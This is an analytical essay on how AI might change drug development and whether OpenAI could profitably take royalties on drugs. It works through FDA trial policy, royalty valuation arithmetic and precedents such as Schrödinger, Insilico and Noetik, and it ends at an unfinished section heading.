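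Requiring fewer trials would also save money, and it doesn't depend on AI. In February, Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence to approve a new drug, instead of two trials. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. McKinsey expects better software and data analysis to raise productivity in running trials by 15–30%. Even if that cut the whole cost of a $100 million trial by 30%, it would save $30 million, while skipping the trial would save $100 million. Skipping a trial may save proportionally less time, because a company can run two trials at once.

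The old rule of requiring two successful trials protected patients from useless drugs that passed one by luck. Prasad and Makary calculate that a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But a drug that works can also fail the second trial. Suppose 100 drugs reach phase 3, 60 of them work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Requiring two successes would let through 49 working drugs and almost never a useless one. Requiring one would let through 54 working drugs and one useless one, unless the confirmatory evidence showed that it didn't work.

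The practical effect is probably smaller than this example suggests. Since 1997, the FDA has been able to approve drugs based on one trial, and single trials already support most cancer approvals. BioCentury therefore doubts, in *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), that the policy will bring the "surge" in drug development that Prasad and Makary expect. In Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

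The new default could make AI more useful, though. Confirmatory evidence can include a well-understood mechanism, animal results or data from ordinary medical care. If AI helped a company explain convincingly how its drug works, that explanation could help replace a trial, which would save far more than speeding up paperwork.

The FDA went further for treatments designed for individual patients, where a conventional trial may be impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the agency's 23 February draft guidance on these therapies. The framework could matter a great deal for very rare diseases, but it doesn't help a company test a pill meant for millions of people.

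### Better patients and earlier endpoints

Changing who joins a trial can also save more than running it efficiently. Suppose a drug works in only half of the people with a disease, and a trial needs 400 patients to detect the average benefit. A test that raises the share of responders among those enrolled from 50% to 80% makes the average benefit 1.6 times as large. Because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, the trial now needs about 156. If half of those tested qualify, the company has to screen about 312 people, which is fewer than the 400 it would have enrolled without the test.

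McKinsey estimates that choosing patients better could bring "a 10 percent increase in trial success rates", but doesn't specify whether a 50% success rate would become 55% or 60%. With the trial costs and success rates used earlier, the trial cost per approved drug would fall by 17% if each phase's success rate rose by a tenth, and by 34% if each rose by ten percentage points.

Finding the test is hard because a company has to know what distinguishes the patients who respond, and models are still poor at predicting how cells and patients react to a drug. A narrower trial may also lead to approval for fewer patients.

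Trials can also adapt as results arrive. A cancer trial might enroll more patients in the group whose tumors are shrinking and close the groups that are doing badly. McKinsey searched trial descriptions for terms associated with adaptive and other nonstandard designs, and found 18 such cancer trials starting in 2015 and 70 in 2024. Researchers can run these trials without AI, although AI may help plan them.

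The wait itself gets shorter only if researchers can judge a drug by an earlier result. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. National data later showed a dramatic change in deaths. If a company could replace a two-year measure of survival with a six-month measure of tumor response, it would save 18 months on a single trial, as much time as a 20% cut to all of clinical development would save.

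Blood counts and tumor size are surrogate endpoints, which stand in for what patients care about. They can mislead, because a drug may shrink tumors without helping anyone live longer. Prasad and Makary therefore warn that the FDA may still ask for another trial when a result is based on a surrogate or short-term outcome, so a company can't count on both an early endpoint and a single trial. AI could help find better surrogates, but researchers would have to check them against what eventually happened to patients.

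### OpenAI buys Orchestra Bio

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had acquired Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose software helps drug companies coordinate their development programs. According to *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026), scientists can ask its AI agents to monitor studies, track timelines and spot possible delays. The software also shows how a change in one part of a program may affect the others. For example, if a factory fell behind in making a drug, a manager would want to know which trial sites would open late.

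The agents gather information and suggest responses, but scientists and program leaders make the decisions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026). A good reason to keep people in charge is that an agent's wrong answer could become the basis for the next decision, as Mukherjee (2026) warns in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*. For example, an agent that misread a delivery date could disrupt the schedule of a whole trial.

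OpenAI plans to combine Orchestra with its Rosalind models and tools. It wrote that drug developers must coordinate many departments and outside partners, often using "disconnected systems". This suggests that OpenAI, like Makary, attributes part of the delay to handing work from one team to another, and not only to a shortage of scientific ideas. It disclosed neither a price nor a release date for the combined tools, so the purchase doesn't show how important OpenAI thinks the problem is.

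Orchestra also fits Albergotti's comparison with Microsoft Word, because a drug company could pay an ordinary fee for software that keeps a trial on schedule.

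## What a royalty would be worth to OpenAI and to a biotech company

OpenAI receives a fee within weeks, whether or not the drug works. It would wait about a decade for a royalty, and would never receive one from roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials. The percentage therefore has to be high enough to make up for the wait and the risk. Albergotti rejects the exchange without estimating the value of the royalty or of the AI provided in return. On reasonable assumptions, a royalty of well under 1% could pay for a modest amount of AI, and a biotech company short of cash might be glad to offer it. But no royalty on an ordinary drug could repay the billions of dollars of computing that Altman had in mind.

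### The formula and an example

Biotech investors usually value a drug by its risk-adjusted present value. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* (2025), a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, calls this the most popular method in the field. For a royalty, it works out as:

*value today = royalty rate × chance of approval × Σ Sₜ / (1 + d)ᵗ*

*Sₜ* is the drug's sales in year *t*, and Σ means adding up the yearly amounts. The discount rate, *d*, is the royalty owner's yearly cost of capital. At 10%, a dollar received a year from now is worth 91 cents today.

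A hypothetical drug about to enter phase 1 has a 10% chance of approval. If approved, it would launch after 8 years and sell $500 million a year for 12 years, or $6 billion in all. At a 10% discount rate, the first year's sales, which arrive at the end of year 9, are worth $212 million today, and the last year's are worth $74 million. All 12 years of sales are worth $1.59 billion today, or $159 million after multiplying by the 10% chance of approval.

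A 1% royalty on this drug is therefore worth about $1.6 million. To break even, OpenAI would need a royalty of about 0.3% if it supplied $500,000 worth of AI, or about 31% if it supplied $50 million worth.

The formula doesn't include AI's contribution to the drug, so OpenAI would collect the same royalty even if its models had barely helped. Albergotti's doubts about the models affect whether a company would want the AI, but they don't make the royalty worthless.

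### How realistic the assumptions are

The 10% chance of approval fits the industry's record. *Assessing the Financial Value of Decentralized Clinical Trials* (DiMasi, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses 11.8% in a similar model of a drug's value.

Eight years to launch is slightly optimistic. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Returns Grow Again, But Deloitte Warns Progress is ‘Fragile’* reports that drugs now take 100 months to get from phase 1 to an application for approval. With another ten months for the FDA's review, the launch would come just over a year later than assumed, and the royalty would be worth about a tenth less.

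A patent allows roughly twelve years of sales. According to WIPO, many large companies file for a patent about 8 to 10 years before a possible launch, which leaves 10 to 12 years of a standard 20-year patent. *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* found that years 10 to 13 accounted for 27% of the first 13 years' value for small-molecule drugs and 33% for biologics (drugs made from living cells). A royalty that ended after nine years would therefore lose a good part of its value.

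Sales are much harder to estimate. *Quantifying Market Trajectories* (Tendler, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) covers 391 drugs launched in the US since 2000. Median US sales in a drug's best year were $462 million, but the mean was $1,132 million because a few drugs sold far more than the rest. For drugs not backed by one of the 20 largest drugmakers, the median was $293 million and the mean was $691 million.

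The mean is the right figure for an expected value, since a royalty's value includes the chance of a rare huge success. But drugs in the same study took about six years to reach their best year of sales. If the hypothetical drug's annual sales rose steadily for six years to $691 million and stayed there for another six, its expected discounted sales would be $155 million, almost the same as with a flat $500 million a year.

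Sales outside the US would add to this. But Tendler and colleagues left out drugs with less than five years of sales data, which probably removed some early flops. In *Sales Revenues for New Therapeutic Agents*, Wouters, Kesselheim and colleagues found median total worldwide sales of $6.7 billion per drug and a mean of $15.2 billion, over a median of 13.2 years. These totals suggest that $500 million a year is about right for the median drug and low for the mean.

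Forecasts for drugs now in late development are lower. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts their average peak sales at $598 million across the 20 large drugmakers it follows, or $353 million excluding the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs. The second figure is the safer guide for a biotech company that isn't working on obesity.

### Speed, cost and the chance of approval

AI could improve a drug's prospects in several ways, but not all of them make a royalty more valuable. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

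| Change | Expected discounted sales | Value of a 1% royalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $159 million | $1.6 million |
| Discovery costs half as much | $159 million | $1.6 million |
| Launch 1.5 years earlier, still 12 years of sales | $183 million | $1.8 million |
| Launch 1.5 years earlier, patent ends on the same date | $195 million | $1.9 million |
| Chance of approval doubles to 20% | $318 million | $3.2 million |

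A royalty is a share of sales, so OpenAI wouldn't earn more by making discovery cheaper. The customer could still save a lot. Insilico's reported cost of $2.6 million per candidate leaves little to save, but *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine*, a 2020 paper, attributes about a third of the cost of drug development to the work before human trials. Saving $10 million on a candidate would cover the cost of a 6.3% royalty. Friar liked that royalties create a shared interest, but that interest wouldn't extend to keeping the customer's costs down.

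An earlier launch helps because the money arrives sooner, and it helps more if it also adds a year and a half of sales before the patent runs out. In DiMasi and colleagues' model, finishing phase 2 six months sooner raised a drug's value by 5.6%, close to the 4.9% that the formula above gives for six months. Their estimate also includes small savings on running the trials. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Medable, which sells software for running trials remotely.

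The table slightly understates the importance of speed because it compares doubling the chance of approval with a much smaller change, cutting 1.5 years from an eight-year wait. The effects are more similar when the changes are proportionally equal. Cutting the wait by a tenth raises the royalty's value by 8%, while raising the chance of approval by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, raises it by 10%.

Improving the chance of approval could raise the royalty's value more than speeding up development could. The royalty would be worth 2.1 times as much if the drug could launch tomorrow with the same 12 years of sales ahead of it, and ten times as much if approval were certain. Doubling the chance of approval would add as much value as launching the drug more than seven years sooner, which would be less than a year after it entered phase 1.

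Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021) likewise found that success rates in trials matter more than speed or cost for bringing new drugs to market. Szalay, writing for the OECD, makes an exception for the earliest steps of discovery, where doing fewer experiments saves more than failing less often. Those savings would help a biotech company using AI at that stage, but they wouldn't add to OpenAI's royalty.

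OpenAI's 1% royalty is worth about $3 million if AI nearly doubles a drug's odds of approval, as Jayatunga and colleagues say, and half that if AI doesn't change the odds, as Albergotti says.

### Starting before phase 1

OpenAI would probably join a project well before phase 1, since its models are most useful for choosing targets and molecules. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts the usual length of preclinical discovery at five and a half years. That would bring the whole wait to 13.5 years, in line with the 10 to 15 years OpenAI gives for the path from target to approval. Many projects also end without a drug to test, so suppose, as a guess, that half of all projects reach phase 1.

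The next table shows the same drug at different stages. The chances and waiting times for phases 2 and 3 come from DiMasi and colleagues.

| When the deal starts | Wait until launch | Chance of approval | Value of a 1% royalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of discovery | 13.5 years | 5% | $0.5 million |
| Start of phase 1 | 8 years | 10% | $1.6 million |
| Start of phase 2 | 6.4 years | 19.9% | $3.7 million |
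| Start of phase 3 | 3.9 years | 56% | $13 million |
| Launch | None | 100% | $34 million |

A royalty on a newly launched drug is worth about 70 times as much as the same royalty at the start of discovery. On these figures, 3% of sales is worth $102 million at launch, close to the price in the Zoryve deal, and $1.4 million at the start of discovery. The royalty rate in a late-stage deal is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI should ask for.

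Faster discovery makes a royalty worth more when the deal starts this early. If AI cut discovery to 18 months, as Insilico reports, the value of the 1% royalty would rise from $0.5 million to $0.7 million.

### How large a bill a royalty could repay

Even at this early stage, a low royalty would repay a small AI bill. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Biotech Drug Discovery and Product Development*, a 2025 review, puts the cost of screening a billion compounds by computer at about $300,000. The table shows the royalty that would repay this and some larger amounts.

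| AI bill | Royalty needed at the start of phase 1 | Royalty needed at the start of discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $500,000 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| $2.6 million (Insilico's whole cost per candidate) | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| $50 million | 31% | 106% |

A 31% royalty would make most drugs unprofitable. Suppose a company keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after production, marketing and other running costs. A 1% royalty would then take about 3% of its profit, and a 31% royalty would exceed the whole profit.

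A royalty on an ordinary drug would not repay the billions Altman mentions. At 5%, the example drug would have to sell about $63 billion a year to repay $1 billion. Annual sales of Humira, an arthritis drug and one of the best sellers in history, peaked at around $22 billion. A drug that was certain to win approval would need to sell only $6.3 billion a year, but nobody can identify such a drug before phase 1. OpenAI could also spread the cost over about 126 drugs like the one in the example, if the same computing helped to discover all of them.

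A billion-dollar project would be very unusual in any case. Quartz (2026) cites a market-research estimate that the entire drug industry will invest $2.51 billion in AI this year. Such estimates are rough, but this one suggests that the single project Altman imagined would cost as much as a large part of the industry's annual AI spending.

These figures are based on the price a customer would pay for the AI. If OpenAI has idle computers, supplying $500,000 worth of AI may cost it much less than that, and it could accept a lower royalty. The full price is the right measure of its cost when its computers are fully used, because it then has to turn away a paying customer.

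### When giving up a royalty beats paying cash

Whether a royalty is cheaper than cash depends heavily on what the company pays to raise money. WIPO puts this cost of capital at 7–9% a year for many large drugmakers and says small biotech companies may pay substantially more. *Pharmaceutical Asset Valuation* (2018), a guide from the consultancy Alacrita, gives averages of 13.3–13.6% for companies with drugs in trials and 17.7% for companies whose drugs haven't reached trials. The higher a company's rate, the lower the present value of sales it might lose in ten or twenty years.

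| Company | Discount rate | Cost of giving up 1% of sales | Highest royalty worth giving instead of $500,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large drugmaker | 8% | $2.0 million | 0.25% |
| Biotech with drugs in trials | 13.5% | $1.05 million | 0.48% |
| Biotech not yet in trials | 17.7% | $0.66 million | 0.76% |

If OpenAI uses a 10% discount rate, it needs a royalty of at least 0.31%. A biotech company with drugs in trials is better off giving up a royalty below 0.48% than paying cash, so a royalty of, say, 0.4% is better than cash for both sides. The large drugmaker is better off paying cash.

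A 10% discount rate may be too low for OpenAI. Alacrita notes that a discount rate should reflect the risk of the investment. A royalty on a biotech company's drug is risky whoever owns it, so OpenAI's shareholders could reasonably demand the same 13.5% as the biotech company's own investors. OpenAI would then also need a 0.48% royalty, and there would be no gain from trading unless supplying the AI cost OpenAI less than its price or the biotech company couldn't raise the cash at all.

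Higher discount rates than these are common, but they include the risk of failure, which the formula above covers separately with the chance of approval. Alacrita's *Valuing Pharmaceutical Assets* cites a survey of 242 biotech professionals who used an average of 40.1% for early projects. Discounting the invented drug's sales at that rate gives $83 million if approval is treated as certain. Multiplying by the 10% chance of approval as well would count the same risk twice and give only $8 million, so a company that made this mistake would sell its royalties for far too little.

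Selling a royalty has other advantages for a small company, which owes nothing if the drug fails. According to Royalty Pharma's *Market Report* (2025), a company can raise money this way without issuing new shares or giving up control, and without the conditions and fixed repayments of a loan. These advantages are real, though Royalty Pharma has a strong interest in recommending royalties. Nearly 55% of the executives in its survey had become more interested in royalties over the previous three years.

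The AI also has to be worth the royalty to the company. With a 30% profit margin, a company that gives up 1% of sales breaks even if the AI raises its chance of approval from 10% to about 10.3%, ignoring any change in trial costs. That is a very small improvement, and even "marginal gains" could be enough. But no company could tell from its own few trials whether the AI had helped that much, and it would still prefer to pay a fee if that were cheaper.

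### Why the best prospects may decline

A biotech company usually knows more about its drug than OpenAI does. It has seen the failed experiments and knows which results its scientists distrust. This creates adverse selection: when one side can't tell good prospects from bad ones, its offer tends to attract the bad ones.

Suppose half of the companies that want $500,000 worth of AI have drugs with a 15% chance of approval, and the other half have drugs with a 5% chance. OpenAI can't tell them apart, so it asks all of them for a 0.31% royalty, which is worth $500,000 on average at a 10% discount rate. The stronger companies pay cash because the royalty would cost them $750,000, while the weaker companies accept the royalty because it costs them only $250,000. OpenAI therefore gets royalties only on the weaker drugs, and they are worth half the price of the AI it provided.

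Raising the royalty to 0.63% would cover OpenAI's costs on the weaker drugs, but it would make the deal even less attractive to the stronger companies. Albergotti's example of Stephen King is an extreme case of the same problem. King can afford Word and be nearly sure his next book will sell, so he would have very little reason to trade a share of his sales for the software.

By contrast, a promising biotech company would narrowly accept the deal if it discounts at 13.5%, because the 0.31% royalty would then cost it just under $500,000 even with a 15% chance of approval. Adverse selection is therefore worst among rich companies, since the need for cash leads some poorer companies with good drugs to accept.

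OpenAI could limit the damage by offering every company a choice between paying $500,000 and giving up 0.63%. In the example, the stronger companies would choose the fee, so OpenAI would know that the rest had weaker drugs and would charge them accordingly. Savva and Taneri (2014), in *The Role of Equity, Royalty, and Fixed Fees in Technology Licensing*, used a model to show that a university licensing an invention to a better-informed start-up can similarly use royalties to make the start-up reveal what it knows about the invention's prospects.

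*The Licensing of Patents under Asymmetric Information* (Beggs, 1992) also explains royalties by what the licensee privately knows, but in that paper the licensee proposes the terms. If a drug company asked to pay by royalty, OpenAI could likewise infer that the company might be short of cash or might not expect to sell much.

Honest disagreement can have the same effect as hidden information. Analysis Group's *Finding Common Ground*, an interview about valuing biotech companies, warns that investors and entrepreneurs often disagree about a drug's value even when they use the same method. A royalty can help in an ordinary license because the optimistic inventor receives it, but in OpenAI's proposal the inventor pays it. A founder who believes her drug has a 30% chance of success will think a 0.31% royalty costs $1.5 million and will refuse it.

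The royalty works better when OpenAI is more optimistic about its models than the biotech company is. If OpenAI believes its models will raise a drug's chance of approval from 10% to 20% and the company expects no change, OpenAI values a 0.31% royalty at $1 million, while the company thinks it is giving up $500,000. A drugmaker as skeptical as Albergotti should prefer this to paying $500,000 in cash, if it wants the AI at all.

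### What a royalty does to later decisions

A fee has a great advantage over a royalty because it doesn't affect what the company does after paying it. A royalty reduces the company's income from every later sale, which makes further work on the drug less attractive.

For example, suppose a drug has been approved for one disease and might also treat another. A new trial would cost $50 million and is expected to add $200 million in sales. The company would keep $60 million of those sales, leaving $10 million after paying for the trial. A 1% royalty would take $2 million, and the company would still run the trial. A 6% royalty would take $12 million, so the company would drop it. OpenAI would then get nothing from the second disease, and patients would lose a possible treatment. Savva and Taneri call effects like this "value-destroying distortions".

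OpenAI, by contrast, would work harder on a drug if it received a 6% royalty on sales than if it received 0.3%. At 0.3%, doubling the drug's chance of approval is worth only about $500,000 to OpenAI, hardly enough to pay a small team of scientists for a year. A royalty too small to change the drug company's decisions would also do little to motivate OpenAI.

Many licenses therefore combine several kinds of payment. Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve studied contracts with an upfront payment, milestone payments and a royalty, for cases where the inventor doesn't know how much the licensee values the invention and can't control how hard the licensee works on it. A milestone payment would suit OpenAI in some ways. If half of all drugs pass phase 1 and the phase takes two years, a $1.2 million payment due when a drug passes is worth $500,000 today. OpenAI would be paid six years before launch, and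 the payment wouldn't discourage later trials. But the biotech company would have to come up with $1.2 million before it had anything to sell.

Hernández-Murillo and Llobet found that a patent holder shouldn't rely on fixed fees alone when its customers differ, because royalties let it soften competition between them. They also found that society does better with fixed fees only. OpenAI's customers do differ, but a 0.3% royalty would hardly affect a drug's price.

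In these models, the inventor also has a patent, so a company can't legally sell the invention without a license. OpenAI has no such power, because a company can discover a drug with another firm's AI or with none. If Google or Anthropic charges an ordinary fee for an AI model that is about as good, OpenAI can't ask for a royalty that costs much more than that fee.

### Many deals instead of one

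OpenAI could reduce its risk by making many such deals. It has a 90% chance of receiving nothing from one drug, but the chance of no approvals falls to 35% with ten drugs and about 0.5% with 50. With royalties on 100 drugs, it could expect around ten approvals and would usually get between seven and 13.

OpenAI's income would still be unpredictable, because a few drugs earn much of the money. In Wouters and colleagues' data, 7% of the drugs made 38% of the sales. If one approved drug in 14 is a top seller, OpenAI would have about an even chance of owning no royalty on a top seller after 100 deals. The calculation also assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently. If OpenAI's models made the same mistake about a group of targets, many of the drugs could fail for that reason.

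Making more deals would not shorten the wait. Suppose OpenAI supplied $500,000 worth of AI to each of 100 companies with drugs entering phase 1, in exchange for a 0.31% royalty from each. It would put in $50 million and receive nothing for eight years. It would then collect about $16 million a year from ten approved drugs and recover its $50 million during year 12, with no return for the wait. Signing new deals every year would eventually produce a steady income, but the first payment would still take eight years to arrive.

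OpenAI could get money earlier by selling its royalties to an investor. Once a drug has reached phase 3, most of the risk of failure is behind it, and a royalty of 0.31% of its sales would be worth about $4 million. The investor would then be the one waiting for the royalties, and would pay less than $4 million if it wanted a return above 10%.

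## When a tool supplier gets a share of a drug's revenue

Albergotti compares OpenAI to Microsoft offering Stephen King free use of Word in exchange for a share of his next book. Some drug companies have made similar deals. Schrödinger, whose software helped produce zasocitinib, was due about $147 million from Takeda's purchase of the drug. Insilico will earn royalties on any medicines that come from its March 2026 deal with the US drugmaker Eli Lilly. But both suppliers also worked on discovering the drugs. Large drugmakers that wanted only software have generally paid a fee.

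### Reach-through royalties

Suppliers of research tools tried a version of Friar's idea decades ago, claiming "reach-through royalties" on products discovered with their tools. *When Is A Reach-Through License Appropriate* (2002), a guide from the law firm Wiggin and Dana, lists cell lines, animal models, laboratory equipment, databases and computer software among these tools.

The guide explains that a patent on a tool may not cover the drugs that customers find with it. For example, a company could patent a test that shows whether a molecule blocks a certain protein. Customers would need the company's permission to run the test, but a customer that had found a good molecule could make and sell the drug without running the test again. The company would have no claim on those sales unless the customer had agreed to one beforehand.

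The arrangement can suit a small laboratory, which gets an expensive tool without paying upfront. Drug companies have good reason to dislike it, because the toolmaker collects the same percentage whether its tool was essential or only saved a few hours. They also pay for the trials, which usually cost far more than the tool.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had a more practical objection. An NIH working group found that the terms attached to research tools were increasingly keeping scientists from getting them. Negotiations between owners and scientists sometimes failed and sometimes caused long delays. *Research Tools Policies and Practices* (Reichman, Ano and Ferguson, 2010) also describes a wider fear that companies would impose restrictions harmful to academic freedom.

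NIH (1999) responded with guidelines for the researchers it funds. Russo's *Regulating Researchers' 'Picks and Shovels'* includes computer software among the tools the guidelines cover. If NIH funds a tool's development and another NIH-funded project needs the tool, NIH policy calls a reach-through royalty for the provider "inappropriate", even when the tool is patented.

These rules wouldn't stop OpenAI from making a private deal with a biotech company. They could complicate a deal with a university, because NIH expects grant recipients to keep their obligations to a project's other funders consistent with its own requirements.

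### How small royalties add up

A drug developer uses many tools, and several suppliers may each want a percentage of sales. Lawyers call this royalty stacking. Suppose a university takes 3% for discovering the target, one toolmaker 2% for a cell line, another 2% for a screening method, an AI company 4% for designing the molecule, and OpenAI 1%. Together they take 12% of sales. If the developer's profit before royalties is 30% of sales, the royalties equal 40% of that profit.

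Small royalties can add up to enough to stop a trial. In the earlier example, a 6% royalty would take $12 million from a new trial that was expected to earn the developer only $10 million, so the developer would drop it. Six suppliers with 1% each would have the same effect, and they would all get nothing. If each had asked for 0.8%, they would take a total of $9.6 million, the trial would go ahead, and each could expect $1.6 million. But no supplier can save the trial alone. If only one cut its royalty to 0.8%, the total would still be $11.6 million.

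A contract can reduce the problem by lowering one supplier's royalty when the developer owes royalties to others. OpenAI might have to accept such a clause, which could shrink its 1% on the drugs that needed the most outside help. A toolmaker that joins late also has a weak bargaining position, because the developer has already promised part of its profit to someone else.

### Schrödinger and Nimbus

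Schrödinger co-founded Nimbus, the biotech company that sold zasocitinib to Takeda. In LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), another co-founder recalls starting the company with Schrödinger's Ramy Farid in the spring of 2009. Schrödinger and Nimbus discovered the drug together, and Schrödinger owned shares in Nimbus.

Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront and up to $2 billion in commercial milestones, according to Goodwin (2022), the law firm that advised Nimbus. Schrödinger (2023) reported that it owned 3.8% of Nimbus at the end of 2022 and expected $147.3 million from the upfront payment.

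Schrödinger got its money sooner and with less risk because it came from shares rather than a royalty on sales. The first $111.3 million arrived in February 2023, almost 14 years after Nimbus was founded but four years before the FDA's decision on the drug is due. If zasocitinib had failed in phase 3, Takeda would have borne the loss and Schrödinger would have kept its money. In exchange, Takeda gets most of the benefit if the drug sells better than expected.

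Owning shares also avoids arguments about which drug the software helped with, because a shareholder has an interest in every program a company owns. Nimbus's shareholders, for example, also had an interest in the different program that Gilead bought in 2016.

Schrödinger has made similar arrangements with other companies. It also co-founded Morphic, which Lilly bought for about $3.2 billion. Schrödinger's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, records $47.6 million for its Morphic shares. Schrödinger also kept low single-digit royalties on some of Morphic's drugs, according to MedPath. Lilly has since agreed to pay $2.3 billion for Ajax, in which Schrödinger had a stake of about 6% (Schrödinger, 2026). A proportional share of that price would be about $138 million.

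These are the successes, and Schrödinger has worked on many other programs. According to MarketBeat's summary of an earnings call, the whole portfolio has brought in about $650 million in cash so far, including upfront and milestone payments. Schrödinger's software sales were $199.5 million in 2025, so a little over three years of sales at that level would match the portfolio's total.

### Paying for software and paying for discovery

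All 20 of the largest drug companies license Schrödinger's software, and one of them, Novartis, also has a discovery partnership with the company. The two signed a research agreement in November 2024 to find molecules for targets in certain disease areas. Under it, Novartis may owe up to $2.27 billion in milestone payments, plus royalties from mid-single-digit to low double-digit percentages of sales. A separate three-year agreement gave Novartis much more access to the software.

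Novartis can afford to pay for software outright, but it agreed to pay Schrödinger a royalty far higher than the 0.3% or so that would repay $500,000 worth of AI, because Schrödinger agreed to do part of the discovery work. Schrödinger typically provides its partners with both software and experts, who help them find molecules that act on the chosen targets.

In the first quarter of 2026, drug discovery brought Schrödinger $22.9 million, and the work cost it $16.3 million. Software brought in $35.6 million and cost $10.9 million to provide. Before research spending and overheads, Schrödinger therefore kept 29 cents of each dollar from discovery and 69 cents from software. A royalty could eventually make discovery more profitable than software, but Schrödinger has to pay its scientists in the meantime.

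Start-ups may be more willing to give up a share of a drug's revenue for access to software. Hunterbrook Media's *Schrödinger* reports that many of them give the software company Schrödinger royalties and equity, in deals worth tens of millions of dollars, to use its platform. This is the closest precedent for what Friar described. Hunterbrook's investment arm owned Schrödinger stock when the article appeared, so Hunterbrook had a reason to present the business favorably. The start-ups may be paying for Schrödinger's scientists as well as its software.

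### Insilico and Lilly

Lilly's relationship with Insilico began with a software license in 2023, followed by a $100 million partnership in November 2025 and the much larger agreement in March 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech*.

The March deal gave Lilly exclusive worldwide rights to a group of oral drugs that Insilico had in preclinical development. The companies will also work together on targets Lilly chooses. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a $115 million upfront payment, further payments that could bring the total to about $2.75 billion, and tiered royalties, whose percentage changes with the level of sales. It didn't disclose the percentages.

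Lilly agreed to this after using Insilico's software for several years, so it had some basis for judging the technology. But a license to the software wouldn't have given Lilly the drugs. Insilico had already paid to find and test them, and it could have sold the rights to another company. Insilico can sell those exclusive rights only once, whereas it can license the same software to many customers, which gives it another reason to want more money from Lilly if a drug succeeds.

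Insilico Medicine now makes nearly all of its money from drug discovery. The table uses figures from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) and *Commercialization Roadmap Validated with Three-digit Million-dollar Revenue* (2026), and from Schrödinger's annual report.

| Company and period | Software revenue | Drug discovery and development revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
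| Schrödinger, 2025 | $199.5 million (78%) | $56.4 million (22%) |
| Insilico, 2025 | $4.9 million (9%) | $48.9 million (87%) |
| Insilico, first half of 2026 | $2.7 million (3%) | $103.1 million (97%) |

Schrödinger has a sizable drug-discovery software business that doesn't depend on royalties, while Insilico, an AI company, earns more from drugs than from software. Neither company's figures show that royalties already bring in much. Insilico credits its 2026 growth mainly to large upfront payments and also mentions milestone payments.

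The totals in these announcements need some caution, because most of the money beyond the upfront payments depends on drugs that may fail. Only 4% of Lilly's potential $2.75 billion was due upfront. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts the total value of the company's main deals since 2021 at about $11 billion, but its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $106.3 million. The industry's slang for such totals is "biobucks", a word Taylor (2026) uses in *Lilly arms itself with multibodies via $1B pact* for Lilly's December deal with the antibody company Biolojic Design.

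### Antibody companies and Albergotti's Chinese examples

Antibody-discovery companies also sell the antibodies they find rather than the tools for finding them. AbCellera, a Canadian company, screens immune cells for antibodies that could become drugs, and its partners develop them. In 2020 it found bamlanivimab, a COVID-19 treatment, in blood from a recovered patient. Lilly took the antibody through trials, and AbCellera earned hundreds of millions of dollars in royalties.

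The FDA authorized bamlanivimab for emergency use in November 2020, less than a year after the project began, so AbCellera didn't have to wait the usual decade for sales to start. A royalty is much more attractive when sales start that quickly, but the pandemic made that speed possible, and OpenAI can't count on similar conditions.

Albergotti cites deals between large drugmakers and Chinese biotech firms that use AI, but he doesn't give their terms. If the deals resemble Insilico's, the drugmakers are paying for drug candidates and research, and some of the sellers will get a share of sales, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Insilico does much of its discovery work in China. It says its relationship with the Chinese drugmaker Qilu grew from software services into joint research, much as its relationship with Lilly did.

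Such deals would show that AI companies can get royalties from large drugmakers, but not that a drugmaker would pay one for access to a model, as in the proposal Albergotti criticized.

### Noetik's license fee

Noetik, a San Francisco company, gets a large payment for access to its OCTO-VC models, which simulate how tumor cells behave in their surroundings. In January 2026, Noetik announced that the British drugmaker GSK would use the models for five years in research on lung and colorectal cancer. GSK agreed to pay $50 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments, plus an annual subscription of undisclosed size. The announcement doesn't mention a royalty.

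American Pharmaceutical Review's *Noetik Reaches First Milestone in GSK Oncology AI Collaboration* reports that Noetik earned the milestone by installing software that passed agreed tests. Noetik can therefore collect money even if GSK never finds a useful molecule.

On the earlier assumptions, a 1% royalty at the start of discovery is worth about $0.5 million. OpenAI would need such royalties on around 100 projects to match $50 million, and would wait more than a decade for the first payment. Noetik also kept the right to license the models to other companies, according to DCVC's *Noetik’s partnership with GSK puts dollar signs on the AI licensing business*. DCVC, a Noetik investor, considers the GSK deal the first substantial one of its kind.

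GSK was paying for models that Noetik had trained on its own measurements of human tumors, not only for a general ability to reason about biology. It is also paying Noetik to create new datasets. Such data is hard for a rival to copy quickly. A general language model has less to set it apart from competitors trained on the same published papers.

### TuneLab's payment in data

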